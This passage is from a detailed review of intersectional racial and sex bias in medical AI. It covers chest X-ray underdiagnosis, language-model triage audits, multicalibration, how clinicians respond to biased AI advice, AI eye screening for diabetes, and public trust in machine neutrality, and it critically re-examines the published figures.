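| Share of disease missed | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
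| Any disease, Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Any disease, Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, Boston | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, Stanford | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

Resampling removed most of the racial gap for disease in general, but almost none of the gap for fluid around the lungs. The critics therefore seem right about much but not all of the original result. Glocker and colleagues reported race and sex separately, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the gap for Black women would shrink as much.

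Whatever explains the gap, the network still missed 25% of disease in Black patients and 19% in White patients in the actual Boston images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that such a gap is a disadvantage even if it comes from lower prevalence. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If age and base rates are responsible, developers can adjust thresholds or reweight the training data, but if the labels are wrong for one group, someone has to relabel the images.

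### Sex and race in language-model triage

Language models can learn stereotypes about particular combinations of attributes. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time.

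For their own audit, Lee and colleagues took 190 real patients from the Boston emergency department and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent. The table shows the average levels for four of the 12 combinations.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
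|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.87 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

GPT-4o mini rated White women about 0.3 of a level more urgent than White men, but it rated Black women and Black men the same. Claude 3 Haiku's sex gap was instead larger among Black patients (0.23 of a level) than among White patients (0.05). Comparing only men and women would have averaged these gaps within each model and hidden both patterns.

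The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, between Native Hawaiian women (2.38) and White men (3.05). Lee and colleagues write that White men were the lowest priority in every model, but this is true of only three of the seven in their own figures, counting one tie. GPT-4o gave American Indian men and women the lowest priority.

In four models, levels differed significantly across the 12 combinations. This is limited evidence of an intersectional effect, because the test detects any difference among the 12 averages, including a difference by race alone.

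The averages for four of the models also seem to come from fewer than 190 patients. Triage levels are whole numbers, so an average over 190 patients must be a multiple of 1/190, and GPT-4o mini's averages are not. They fit 65 patients, and the averages for GPT-4o and the two Claude models fit between 42 and 60. Lee and colleagues give no reason for this. If they left out patients whose level never changed, the largest gap across all 190 would be about 0.23 of a level instead of 0.66.

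Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men in GPT-4o mini to 0.23 of a level. But in GPT-4o, the differences across the 12 combinations were significant only with step-by-step reasoning, which is at odds with Lee and colleagues' report that it consistently reduced bias.

Newer models may do better, at least on pain. The November 2026 audit by Young and Matthews used the Q-Pain cases and combined race with sex. In 237 of 238 comparisons with White men, it ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings. Any effect on ratings that is specific to Black women is therefore probably small.

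### Income, housing and gender identity

There is less research on other combinations, and much of it cannot separate the effects of each attribute. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive illness, each presented with 33 different patient identities and once with no identity. Compared with the versions that stated no identity, the models' odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients.

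Homeless patients of every race had higher odds, so homelessness itself probably explains most of the first figure. The second is harder to interpret because the researchers did not compare all four combinations of race and gender identity, so they cannot tell whether being both Black and transgender has an extra effect. Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a design with every combination might reveal patterns that theirs missed.

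*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* audited three Chinese models using all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance status, with two categories for each. The models suggested sending patients to another hospital more often if the patients belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance. But the study compared only one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show how often the models would refer a patient with all three disadvantages, although the researchers had the data to check.

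*Dr. Bias* (2025) simulated health questions from people of different sex, age and ethnicity, and found that the models' answers differed more when these attributes were combined. But the study measured features of the language, and a differently worded answer isn't necessarily worse advice. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing plans for 96 patient profiles that varied in sex, age, income, education and residence, and senior nurses rated the quality of 500 of them.

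Models can also infer a patient's gender from other attributes. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) found that models relied on stereotypes about social details in French patient records when making decisions about gender. Outside medicine, Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* that the same combination of attributes produced different biased answers in different contexts. None of these studies reports a result for disability or language combined with another attribute.

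### Why small groups are hard to test

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used six racial categories, two sexes, five age bands and three types of insurance, which make 180 combinations. If an auditor tested each one at the usual 5% level, about nine would look significantly different by chance even if the system treated everyone equally.

Dividing patients by more than one characteristic also makes each group smaller, so its error rate is harder to estimate. In the opening example, the system missed 20 of 100 ill Black women. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share missed and *n* is the number of ill patients. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 7.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. The ten-point difference from Black men has a margin of error of 9.8 points,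 so its range only just excludes zero.

Real subgroups can be much smaller than that, even in a large collection. The Boston test set had 36,421 images. The next table estimates how many images remain in a subgroup as attributes are added, assuming the attributes are unrelated, 70% of the images show disease and the network misses disease in 20% of those.

| Group | Images | Images showing disease | Margin of error |
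|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 2,300 | 1,600 | 2 points |
| Hispanic women | 1,100 | 780 | 3 points |
| Hispanic women on Medicaid | 100 | 70 | 9 points |
| Hispanic women on Medicaid, aged 20–40 | 20 | 14 | about 20 points |

If the network missed 3 of those last 14 images, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 48%. The actual numbers will differ, because Medicaid patients are probably younger than average and many images lack race and insurance data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members, which is sensible statistically but means that a published audit can lack any information about patients in those groups.

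Larger datasets help only if researchers report results for combinations of demographic groups. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1.3 million images. The biggest gaps were by age, with rates of missed disease differing by up to 28 percentage points. The conference abstract gives results for age, sex and race separately.

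### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a method for correcting risk scores in many overlapping groups at once. The computer scientists Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018. Ordinary calibration within groups might check scores for women and for Black patients. Multicalibration also checks scores for Black women, Black women over 60 and any other group the developers list.

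1. The developers list the groups and set a tolerance, such as two percentage points.
2. They sort patients into bands by predicted risk, for example everyone with a risk of 15% to 25%.
3. For each group in each band, they compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who turned out to be ill.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, they shift the predictions for that group and band by the difference.
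5. They check all the groups again and repeat until every difference is within the tolerance.

Suppose the score gives a risk of 20% to 400 patients, 100 from each of the four groups in the opening example. The illness develops in 25 White men, 15 White women, 15 Black men and 25 Black women. The score is perfectly calibrated for each sex and each race, but too low for Black women. Raising their predicted risk to 25% makes the average prediction for women 22.5%, although only 20% became ill. The next rounds fix this by lowering the predicted risk for White women to 15%, and then correct the predictions for the two groups of men.

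The corrections must eventually stop, because each one lowers the score's mean squared error, which can't fall below zero. If the patients in a group and band make up a share *m* of all patients, and their average prediction is wrong by *d*, the correction lowers the error by *m* × *d*². Raising the predicted risk for Black women in the example lowers it by 0.25 × 0.05², or 0.000625.

Multicalibration doesn't solve the shortage of data. Estimating a 20% risk to within five points takes about 250 patients for each group in each risk band, so developers have to leave out small groups or accept unreliable corrections. Multicalibration also can't protect a group that can't be identified from the records, such as patients whose disability nobody wrote down.

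Multicalibration can't correct for a wrong label. The commercial score that predicted cost was already well calibrated for cost in Black and White patients, so multicalibration would have left its main fault, the choice of cost as the label, in place. Even with a good label, fairness measures still conflict when base rates differ between groups, and the method is still open to the objection of disparate treatment if race is one of the characteristics used to define the groups.

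Corrections for bias may also fail at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of X-ray models on Boston images, many using other methods for reducing bias. In detecting collapsed lungs, models with smaller gaps between Black women and White men in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere (a correlation of −0.50).

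### Whether researchers test clinicians this way

Researchers seem to test clinicians for intersectional bias less often than they test machines. Young and Matthews review evidence on human clinicians and pain, most of which concerns race or sex separately. The St Andrews review of treatment differences covered only sex and gender.

The 1999 chest pain experiment, in which physicians referred only Black women less often, is an important exception. If a quarter of the 720 physicians saw each group, the interaction between race and sex is 11.8 percentage points, give or take 9.5. That is reasonable evidence of an effect specific to Black women, but the effect's size is very uncertain.

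Comparisons of only two groups are less useful. The radiologist study by Yang and colleagues compared Black women with White men, as did the Stanford trial that showed physicians a video of a patient, so neither separates the effects of race and sex.

The imbalance is probably mainly due to the extra participants needed for each added version of a case in a clinician experiment. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a five-point racial gap would take about 160 clinicians. Detecting a five-point interaction between race and sex would take about 630, because the estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two.

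Hospital records are a cheaper way to study clinicians. The Californian triage data cover 5.3 million visits, which should include enough by Black women to estimate their undertriage rate precisely. The published rates were higher for Black patients but lower for women, so they don't show the rate for Black women.

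## What happens when clinicians act on a system's advice

Most medical software advises a clinician, who then makes the decision. Clinicians may notice a biased program's mistakes and prevent much of the harm, or they may follow a fair program more readily for some patients than for others, which could limit its benefit. It matters to patients whether clinicians treat groups more equally with a program's advice than without it. Experiments can test this by comparing decisions made under both conditions, but the study of the cost score could not show whom doctors would have chosen without the score.

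### The same advice about different patients

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing tiredness and breathlessness after a walk. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors used the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change the answer. The advice was a prepared text for two questions, and the physicians could question ChatGPT themselves for the other two.

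| | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct after the advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The advice raised scores by about 18 percentage points in both groups of physicians, so the gap between them barely changed. That gap favoured the Black woman, although an earlier study with the same videos had found the opposite. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have taken more care because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that physicians' bias isn't consistent.

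The researchers conclude that the advice did not introduce or worsen bias, but this depends partly on how one measures bias. Accuracy rose by 18 points for both patients. Because physicians started with more wrong answers about the White man, that gain corrected about a third of the errors about him and nearly half of those about the Black woman. Wrong answers about him were 1.4 times as common as wrong answers about her before the advice, and 1.75 times as common afterwards. With only 25 physicians for each patient, the trial could also easily have missed a five-point change in the accuracy gap.

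The trial tested a single case, and most of the improvement came from one question, about triage. Only 12% of physicians in each group initially gave the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a written description of the abnormal heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot a subtle change in an image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. The trial used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023. When the researchers tried the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

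The prepared advice didn't vary with the patient's race or sex, so the trial shows how physicians use fair advice, but not whether they would resist biased advice. It also can't show whether good advice removes bias against Black women, because these physicians had no such bias. In Reissman's *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients*, Damon Centola, one of the researchers, acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened if the physicians' first answers had been more biased.

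Even a program that is equally accurate for all patients can widen a gap between groups of patients. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each doctor could list up to three diagnoses per image. Dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and primary care doctors for 19%, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

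The doctors then saw a suggestion from an image reader. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. The basic version of the image reader was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy for all skin tones. On the eight main diseases in the study, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and of primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But among primary care doctors, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points. The same analysis estimated the overall gain at eight points, so patients with dark skin probably still benefited, though less than patients with light skin.

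Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they are less able to judge whether a suggestion is right. Consistent with this explanation, primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they had any help. Among dermatologists, the accuracy gap between skin tones did not grow significantly. For leading diagnoses, however, the difference between the two kinds of doctor could be due to chance (p = 0.227). The evidence for a difference is stronger when all the listed diagnoses count (p = 0.034).

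A developer who tested this image reader on its own would have found it fair. But its fairness to patients in practice depends on who uses it, so a clinic staffed by generalists can't rely on a test done with specialists.

### Deliberately biased advice

Other researchers have given clinicians biased advice on purpose. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned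 that he was Muslim.

Some participants got no advice. The others got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version was unbiased, and the other recommended calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. Training GPT-2 on 2,000 short sentences was enough to produce this bias. The advice was either a recommendation, such as "you should call for police help", or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows how the man's identity affected clinicians' odds of calling the police.

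| Advice to clinicians | Odds ratio, Black compared with white men | Odds ratio, Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias. When given biased recommendations, they called the police significantly more often for Black and Muslim men. The odds ratio for Black men was 1.54, so if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for 40% of Black men. Clinical experience did little to reduce the effect, as the odds ratios for the other participants were 1.55 and 1.72.

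Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed people to keep making unbiased decisions. For race, however, the difference between recommendations and flags (1.54 and 1.12) could be due to chance. The better evidence is that clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when the biased model recommended it, but no higher when it only raised a flag.

Clinicians paid some attention to flags from the unbiased model, so the flags were not useless. Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were unreasonably many of them. If so, a model with a subtler bias might still mislead them. The result without advice also needs caution because the summaries stated the man's race openly, which may have put participants on their guard. Indicating his race through a name or an accent might have revealed more prejudice.

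Another proposed safeguard is to show clinicians the reasoning behind a program's advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for that reasoning to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read real cases of respiratory failure, with X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

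The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from models the researchers had trained to use a shortcut. One of these predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, which should have been a clear warning.

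| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models, though the data are consistent with a benefit of up to about seven points. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as ordinary predictions raised it. At those rates, clinicians without heatmaps would be more accurate with no AI if more than about one in five predictions were biased. These figures measure accuracy across all the cases, not the gap between older and younger patients. But if a model gives bad advice only about people over 80, the resulting treatment errors will affect only that group.

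The doctors in the skin disease experiment resisted wrong advice much better. An incorrect suggestion lowered the accuracy of their leading diagnoses by only 1.2 points, and they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. They committed to a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, and they learned the right answer after every image, so they could find out how often the program was wrong. Either could explain the difference, as could the fact that the program's mistakes didn't follow a planted pattern. Groh and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the three buttons changed how often doctors made the suggestion their leading diagnosis, by nine percentage points.

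### When the biased system is withdrawn

A hospital that discovers a system is biased can switch it off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people stop making a biased system's mistakes once it is gone. They invented a disease called Lindsay syndrome and asked participants to diagnose it from images of tissue with 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice test.

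Some participants then saw each sample with a label above it, "positive" or "negative", supposedly from an AI system. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong for the ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, although the correct answer was visible in the image. These ten samples were the main test because participants made almost no mistakes on the others.

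In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI help misclassified 2.2 of the ten misleading samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. The second and third experiments had 199 and 197 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The table shows the share of misleading samples they misclassified.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
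|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI help, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI help, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI help | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people who had used the biased system made over three times as many errors once it was removed as people who had never used it. In the third, participants' errors did not fall significantly when the system was switched off, even though the screen showed that it was off. People who had worked alone first and classified almost all the misleading samples correctly still began to make the system's mistakes as soon as it was available.

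People also applied the bias to new cases. In both of these experiments, the phase without AI included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. The difference was smaller in the second experiment, at 2.9 compared with 2.2.

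In the second experiment, 58% of the people with AI help reported noticing errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. Noticing that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to avoid copying them. Some people also followed the AI much more than others, which the averages don't show.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people who have been relying on a system may need time to start examining the samples carefully again, or that they may have learned a new rule from its answers. If the first explanation is right, the errors should fade with practice, but a clinician who has learned a wrong rule may need retraining. The experiments don't settle which explanation is correct.

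These results are only indirect evidence about clinicians. None of the experiments recruited medical staff, and a doctor may be harder to mislead about a real disease than a student is about an invented one. The bias concerned a pattern of coloured cells rather than a group of patients. The phase without AI also came in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day. The closest clinical evidence that Vicente and Matute cite is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

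### Warning people about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments, which used nearly the same task to test whether a warning at the start would help. In the first, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. The other two, with 198 and 243 people from Prolific, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table again shows the share of misleading samples that people got wrong.

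| Experiment | Information about errors | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |

In all three experiments, people who read about the risk of error made fewer mistakes than those who didn't, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the phase with AI. The second experiment gives the best support, because the warned group made significantly fewer errors overall. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

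After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, the warned group no longer differed significantly from a group that had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so chance could explain the result. Warnings also had no clear effect on how people classified the samples with equal numbers of cells.

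A hospital might as well include a warning, since it costs almost nothing, and the warning should probably state the system's error rate instead of its accuracy. But the hospital shouldn't rely on the warning to correct for a system's bias. In the first phase of the third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning got 32% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 4% for people who worked alone.

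### Eye screening for diabetes

All of these experiments used written cases, videos or images, and nobody's care depended on the answers. Results from real patients are available for autonomous eye screening, in which software makes the diagnosis without a clinician. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so American guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination for adults with the disease. Many patients miss it because it requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist. With the LumineticsCore system, a camera operator photographs the retina at an ordinary clinic visit, and the software reports whether the patient has diabetic eye disease.

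Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing the system in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of patients who had an eye examination in 2019 with the share in 2021, counting examinations by either the software or a specialist. Each year's data covered more than 17,000 patients.

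| Share examined | Clinics that got the AI, 2019 | Same clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Hispanic | 46.8% | 49.1% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

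After adjusting for differences between the patients, the study found that the examination rate rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics with the AI than at clinics without it. Among the larger racial groups, Black patients had the largest adjusted increase, at 12.2 points, compared with 5.8 for White patients. At clinics without the AI, the rate for Black patients fell by 0.6 points.

Huang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in equity, and emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. That comparison rests on only about 200 Asian patients a year at the AI clinics. Black and White patients had almost identical rates at those clinics in 2019, so the system created a gap of about six points in favour of Black patients. That may be a good result, because Black patients with diabetes more often have eye disease that threatens their sight.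 *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* puts the rates of such disease at 8.7% for Black patients, 7.1% for Hispanic patients and 3.6% for White patients.

The rate rose by only 2.8 points among patients who preferred a language other than English, and Hispanic patients did no better at clinics with the AI than at clinics without it. Both groups were small, so these estimates are uncertain. The hospital system also didn't choose the clinics at random. Patients at the AI clinics were poorer on average, and the clinics may have differed in how they recovered from the pandemic or in what else they did to get people tested.

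A randomised trial rules out such differences between clinics. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, either to an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist with extra education about why the examination mattered. The research team's listed affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system. All 81 patients in the AI group had an eye examination, while 18 of the 82 in the referral group (22%) had one within six months.

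This could matter for equity because, at the start of the trial, 22 of the 58 Black participants (38%) had never had a diabetic eye examination, compared with 6 of the 86 White participants (7%). The Black participants had generally had diabetes for less time, which seems to explain much of the difference. When the examination took place during the visit, everyone got it, so there was no racial gap in who was examined.

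But an examination protects a patient's sight only if treatment follows. The software reported eye disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw a specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the other group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have a disease, while the others had only received a routine referral. The nine who didn't see a specialist were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid, though with so few patients this could be due to chance. Removing a barrier to testing may therefore shift some of the inequality to specialist care.

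Many of those 25 patients didn't need the second visit. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated that the software had detected every case of disease but correctly cleared only 78.9% of healthy patients. By those figures, about 15 of the 25 had false alarms. An unnecessary appointment is a burden for a family that struggles to get time off work.

Later reviews also find that patients drop out after screening. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, published in 2026, reports that too few patients take up a referral. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, list other reasons patients may not benefit from screening, including unreadable images, late results and a shortage of treatment.

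### Wider access and fairer judgement

The eye studies measured who got an examination, so they don't show that the software judges Black and White patients' eyes more equally than a specialist would. Wolf and colleagues report that the trial leading to the system's approval found no racial or ethnic bias, but they warn that differences in retinal pigment could bias such a system.

Wider access can help a group even if the software is less accurate for it. Suppose specialists examine 45% of Black patients who have eye disease and recognise it in 95% of those they examine. They find 43% of all cases in the group. If software is used to screen 57% of these patients but detects the disease in only 80% of those screened, it finds 46% of cases. If it is also used to screen 51% of White patients with the disease and detects it in 90% of them, it finds 46% of cases in that group too. An audit of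 the software would show a ten-point gap in underdiagnosis that would not appear in a survey of the whole population.

The audit would still matter, because a Black patient who attends every appointment would be worse off with the software than with a specialist. A hospital could keep the wider access and either correct the software or send borderline images to a specialist. But if specialists had examined no more White patients than Black ones before the software was introduced, withdrawing it because of its underdiagnosis gap, without replacing its examinations, would leave more disease undetected in both groups.

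The benefit also depends on which clinics adopt the system. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that under-resourced clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to do so. If that continues, the software could widen gaps across the country even if it narrows them within the clinics that use it. The 2025 protocol that gives the disease rates by race describes a trial of AI eye screening in American community health centres. Many patients at these centres lack insurance or transport, and fewer than a third of the centres offer eye care on site.

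## The belief that machines are neutral, and its effect on trust

People often assume that a machine is objective, accurate and free of prejudice, a mental shortcut that the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic. Someone who uses it expects fair treatment from a program because it is a program, without asking what data it learned from or whether anyone has tested it on different groups. A Black patient who thought this way would have wrongly expected fair treatment from the commercial score that predicted cost.

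*Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item questionnaire that measures how strongly a person holds this belief. It also identifies six kinds of description that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Fairness and rigidity are closely related, because a machine that applies one rule to every patient can't favour one over another but may also overlook what is unusual about a particular patient.

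Surveys often merge three separate questions: whether people believe a system is unbiased, whether they trust it, and whether they would choose it over a person. Someone might think a program is unbiased but distrust it because they also think it is inaccurate. Someone else might trust the program but still choose a doctor because they want to talk to a human.

### Believing, trusting and choosing

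*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) reports a March 2021 survey of 203 American adults. Respondents thought human professionals were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions, though this comparison doesn't show that they thought AI was free of bias. They still strongly preferred a human to decide whom an emergency room should treat first and when a patient could go home. They split almost evenly on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI for a diagnosis.

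A much larger survey found a similar combination of views. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports that 51% of people who saw racial or ethnic bias in medicine as a problem thought more use of AI would reduce it. According to MobiHealthNews' *Survey*, 15% of this group thought AI would make it worse. These figures exclude people who saw no such problem, so they don't mean that half of all Americans expect AI to make medicine fairer.

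The machine heuristic explains only some of this optimism. AI Business' *60% of Americans Don't Trust AI in Health care* reports that 36% of those concerned about bias cited AI's neutrality as a reason it could help. People who expected no change pointed out that the training data and the programmers could be biased too.

People's trust and choices can also diverge. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in mid-2024. Each participant read about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The odds ratios in the table compare each source with the doctor using a calculator.

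| | Doctor alone | Doctor with calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of trusting the recommendation | 1.35 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Odds of intending to follow it | 0.88 (not significant) | 1 | 0.84 |
| Share who preferred this source, depending on the decision | roughly 25–42% | 40–54% | 18–21% |

People trusted the doctor alone most, but for five of the six decisions more of them preferred a doctor with a calculator. AI reduced people's trust much more than it reduced their intention to follow the advice. The definitions given to participants may have contributed to these results, because they described calculators as using simple maths and AI as not always able to explain its predictions.

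People's behavior can also differ from the preferences they report in surveys. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults used AI chatbots, and half of those users had asked one what was causing their symptoms. Yet only 29% of the people who used chatbots for health said they would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Many had practical reasons for asking a chatbot, such as speed (55% of chatbot users) and low cost (43%), and 35% wanted information about matters they were uncomfortable talking about. Some of them may have felt that a machine wouldn't judge them, but Pew didn't ask about this.

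### When people expect prejudice

Outside medicine, experiments show more clearly when a belief in impartiality affects people's choices. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager would decide and one where an AI program would. They rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI), and the average was 4.2. But 77% chose the manager, who they also thought would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one participant objected that a machine would not consider their charm.

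A second experiment, with 369 people, covered hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. When the human decider was biased in the participants' favour, 63% chose the human over a computer program. The share was 37% when participants didn't know which way the bias ran, and 19% when it ran against them. People seem to value impartiality most when they expect bias to hurt them. However, participants were told that the program had no demographic preferences. The experiment shows that people prefer a machine guaranteed to be impartial to a prejudiced person, but a hospital can't honestly offer that guarantee.

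In seven studies reported in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) found that people assumed algorithms discriminate less than humans because they thought algorithms were more accurate and less emotional. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they expected discrimination.

In *To err is human*, Isaac, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in medicine through six experiments with nearly 1,900 participants. Lehigh University's *To Get Patients to Accept Medical AI, Remind Them of Human Biases* describes the method. The researchers first reminded some participants of human bias, for example by having them study an infographic about common cognitive biases or describe a time when bias had harmed them. Participants then imagined needing a medical recommendation, such as whether to have a coronary bypass, and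 said whether they would prefer it from a person or from AI.

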